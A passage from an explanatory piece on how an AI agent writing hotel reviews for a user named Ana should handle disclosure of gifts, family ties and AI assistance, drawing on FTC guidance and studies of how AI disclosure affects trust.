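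If Ana has no first-hand experience of what she is reviewing, her post is a second-hand report. She can honestly write "My parents stayed here and said the lift was broken", and she doesn't need to add a separate notice because the wording shows how she knows. But sites such as SmartCustomer don't accept second-hand accounts. The agent can suggest that her parents write their own review.

A paid reviewer can still describe a real experience, but the payment gives readers a reason to discount the review. Disclosing "The hotel gave me a free dinner for this review" lets a traveller decide how much to discount it. A family tie also calls for disclosure, which can be very short. FTC staff accept a phrase like "my wife's company's" as adequate, so "my cousin's guesthouse" should be enough if Ana has stayed there and the site allows reviews by relatives.

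### Where the notice has to stand

The FTC rule requires certain company insiders to disclose their connection in a way that readers can't avoid. A disclosure doesn't count if readers have to click a link or hover over an icon to see it. FTC staff say that a disclosure in the first line of a review does count, but that a platform's built-in disclosure tool may not be good enough, for example if its label is too small or faint. This standard doesn't formally apply to an ordinary guest like Ana, but her agent could sensibly follow it. Many sites show only the beginning of a long review, so a free dinner mentioned in the last sentence may stay hidden until someone opens the full text.

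If the hotel gave Ana a dinner and the form accepts only stars, the agent has nowhere to disclose the gift and shouldn't post the rating. If the form has an optional text box, the agent can disclose it there.

Even a well-placed disclosure in a review doesn't show up in the site's average rating. Suppose a hotel has 30 ratings that average 3.5 stars. It then gives 20 guests a free dinner, and each of them posts five stars and discloses the dinner in the first line. The average rises to 4.1, and a traveller who sorts hotels by score sees that number but none of the disclosures. FTC staff make the same point about insiders, whose reviews could break the FTC Act despite clear disclosures if they materially raise a product's average. An agent can't fix this, but the site could by leaving paid ratings out of the average or showing them separately.

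No notice makes a false review acceptable. Suppose Ana's agent posts "I slept wonderfully and the staff were lovely" about the guesthouse, under the line "AI-generated, may not describe a real stay". Travellers who believe the notice learn nothing from the review, and those who miss it believe a stay took place when it didn't. The five stars would also raise the guesthouse's average, whether or not anyone read the notice. By contrast, a traveller who reads the notice about the free dinner still gets a true account of the hotel, including the broken lift.

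### What it costs to admit using AI

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose that they used AI are trusted less (*The transparency dilemma*). According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves. Rewording the disclosure didn't prevent this, and it happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

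In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the same researchers looked for the reasons. They asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she used ChatGPT to screen job applicants, and 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Their reasons were that it wasn't common practice, that she was "taking the easy route", or that it seemed insincere. An experiment then supported this explanation, finding that disclosure made the person's conduct seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the work and less authentic, and so lowered trust.

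Only part of this applies to Ana. A manager is paid to read applications, so delegating them can look like neglect, but nobody expects Ana to work hard on a hotel review. Readers do care whether the opinion is hers, which fits Knight and colleagues' finding that people marked down AI-written reviews much less once they knew the customer had been there in person. Using AI may also seem more typical as more people do it, though Schilke and Reimann say it's unclear whether the penalty will fade.

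More encouragingly, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested notices about AI in news articles and found that not every notice reduced trust. The effect depended on the amount of detail, and readers' wish for more openness partly conflicted with their trust in the articles. News readers have different worries from travellers, so the study doesn't show how long an agent's notice should be.

Honest users therefore have a reason to keep quiet about AI. Schilke and Reimann argue that being found out later damages trust even more than admitting it, but that risk is a weak deterrent on a booking site, where nobody is likely to investigate how Ana wrote eighty words. If sites required a notice for every corrected comma, only honest reviewers would comply, and they would lose trust for it. Readers would also see the notice so often that they might stop reading notices about payment.

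It makes more sense for the agent to insist on disclosing money and personal ties, and to let Ana decide whether to disclose AI help with the wording, unless the site has a rule. If she wants to mention AI, her agent can put the stay first: "I stayed three nights in May. AI helped me write this from my notes." The sentence about AI can go at the end of the review, since a traveller who misses it loses very little. If the hotel gave her a free dinner, that belongs in the first line.
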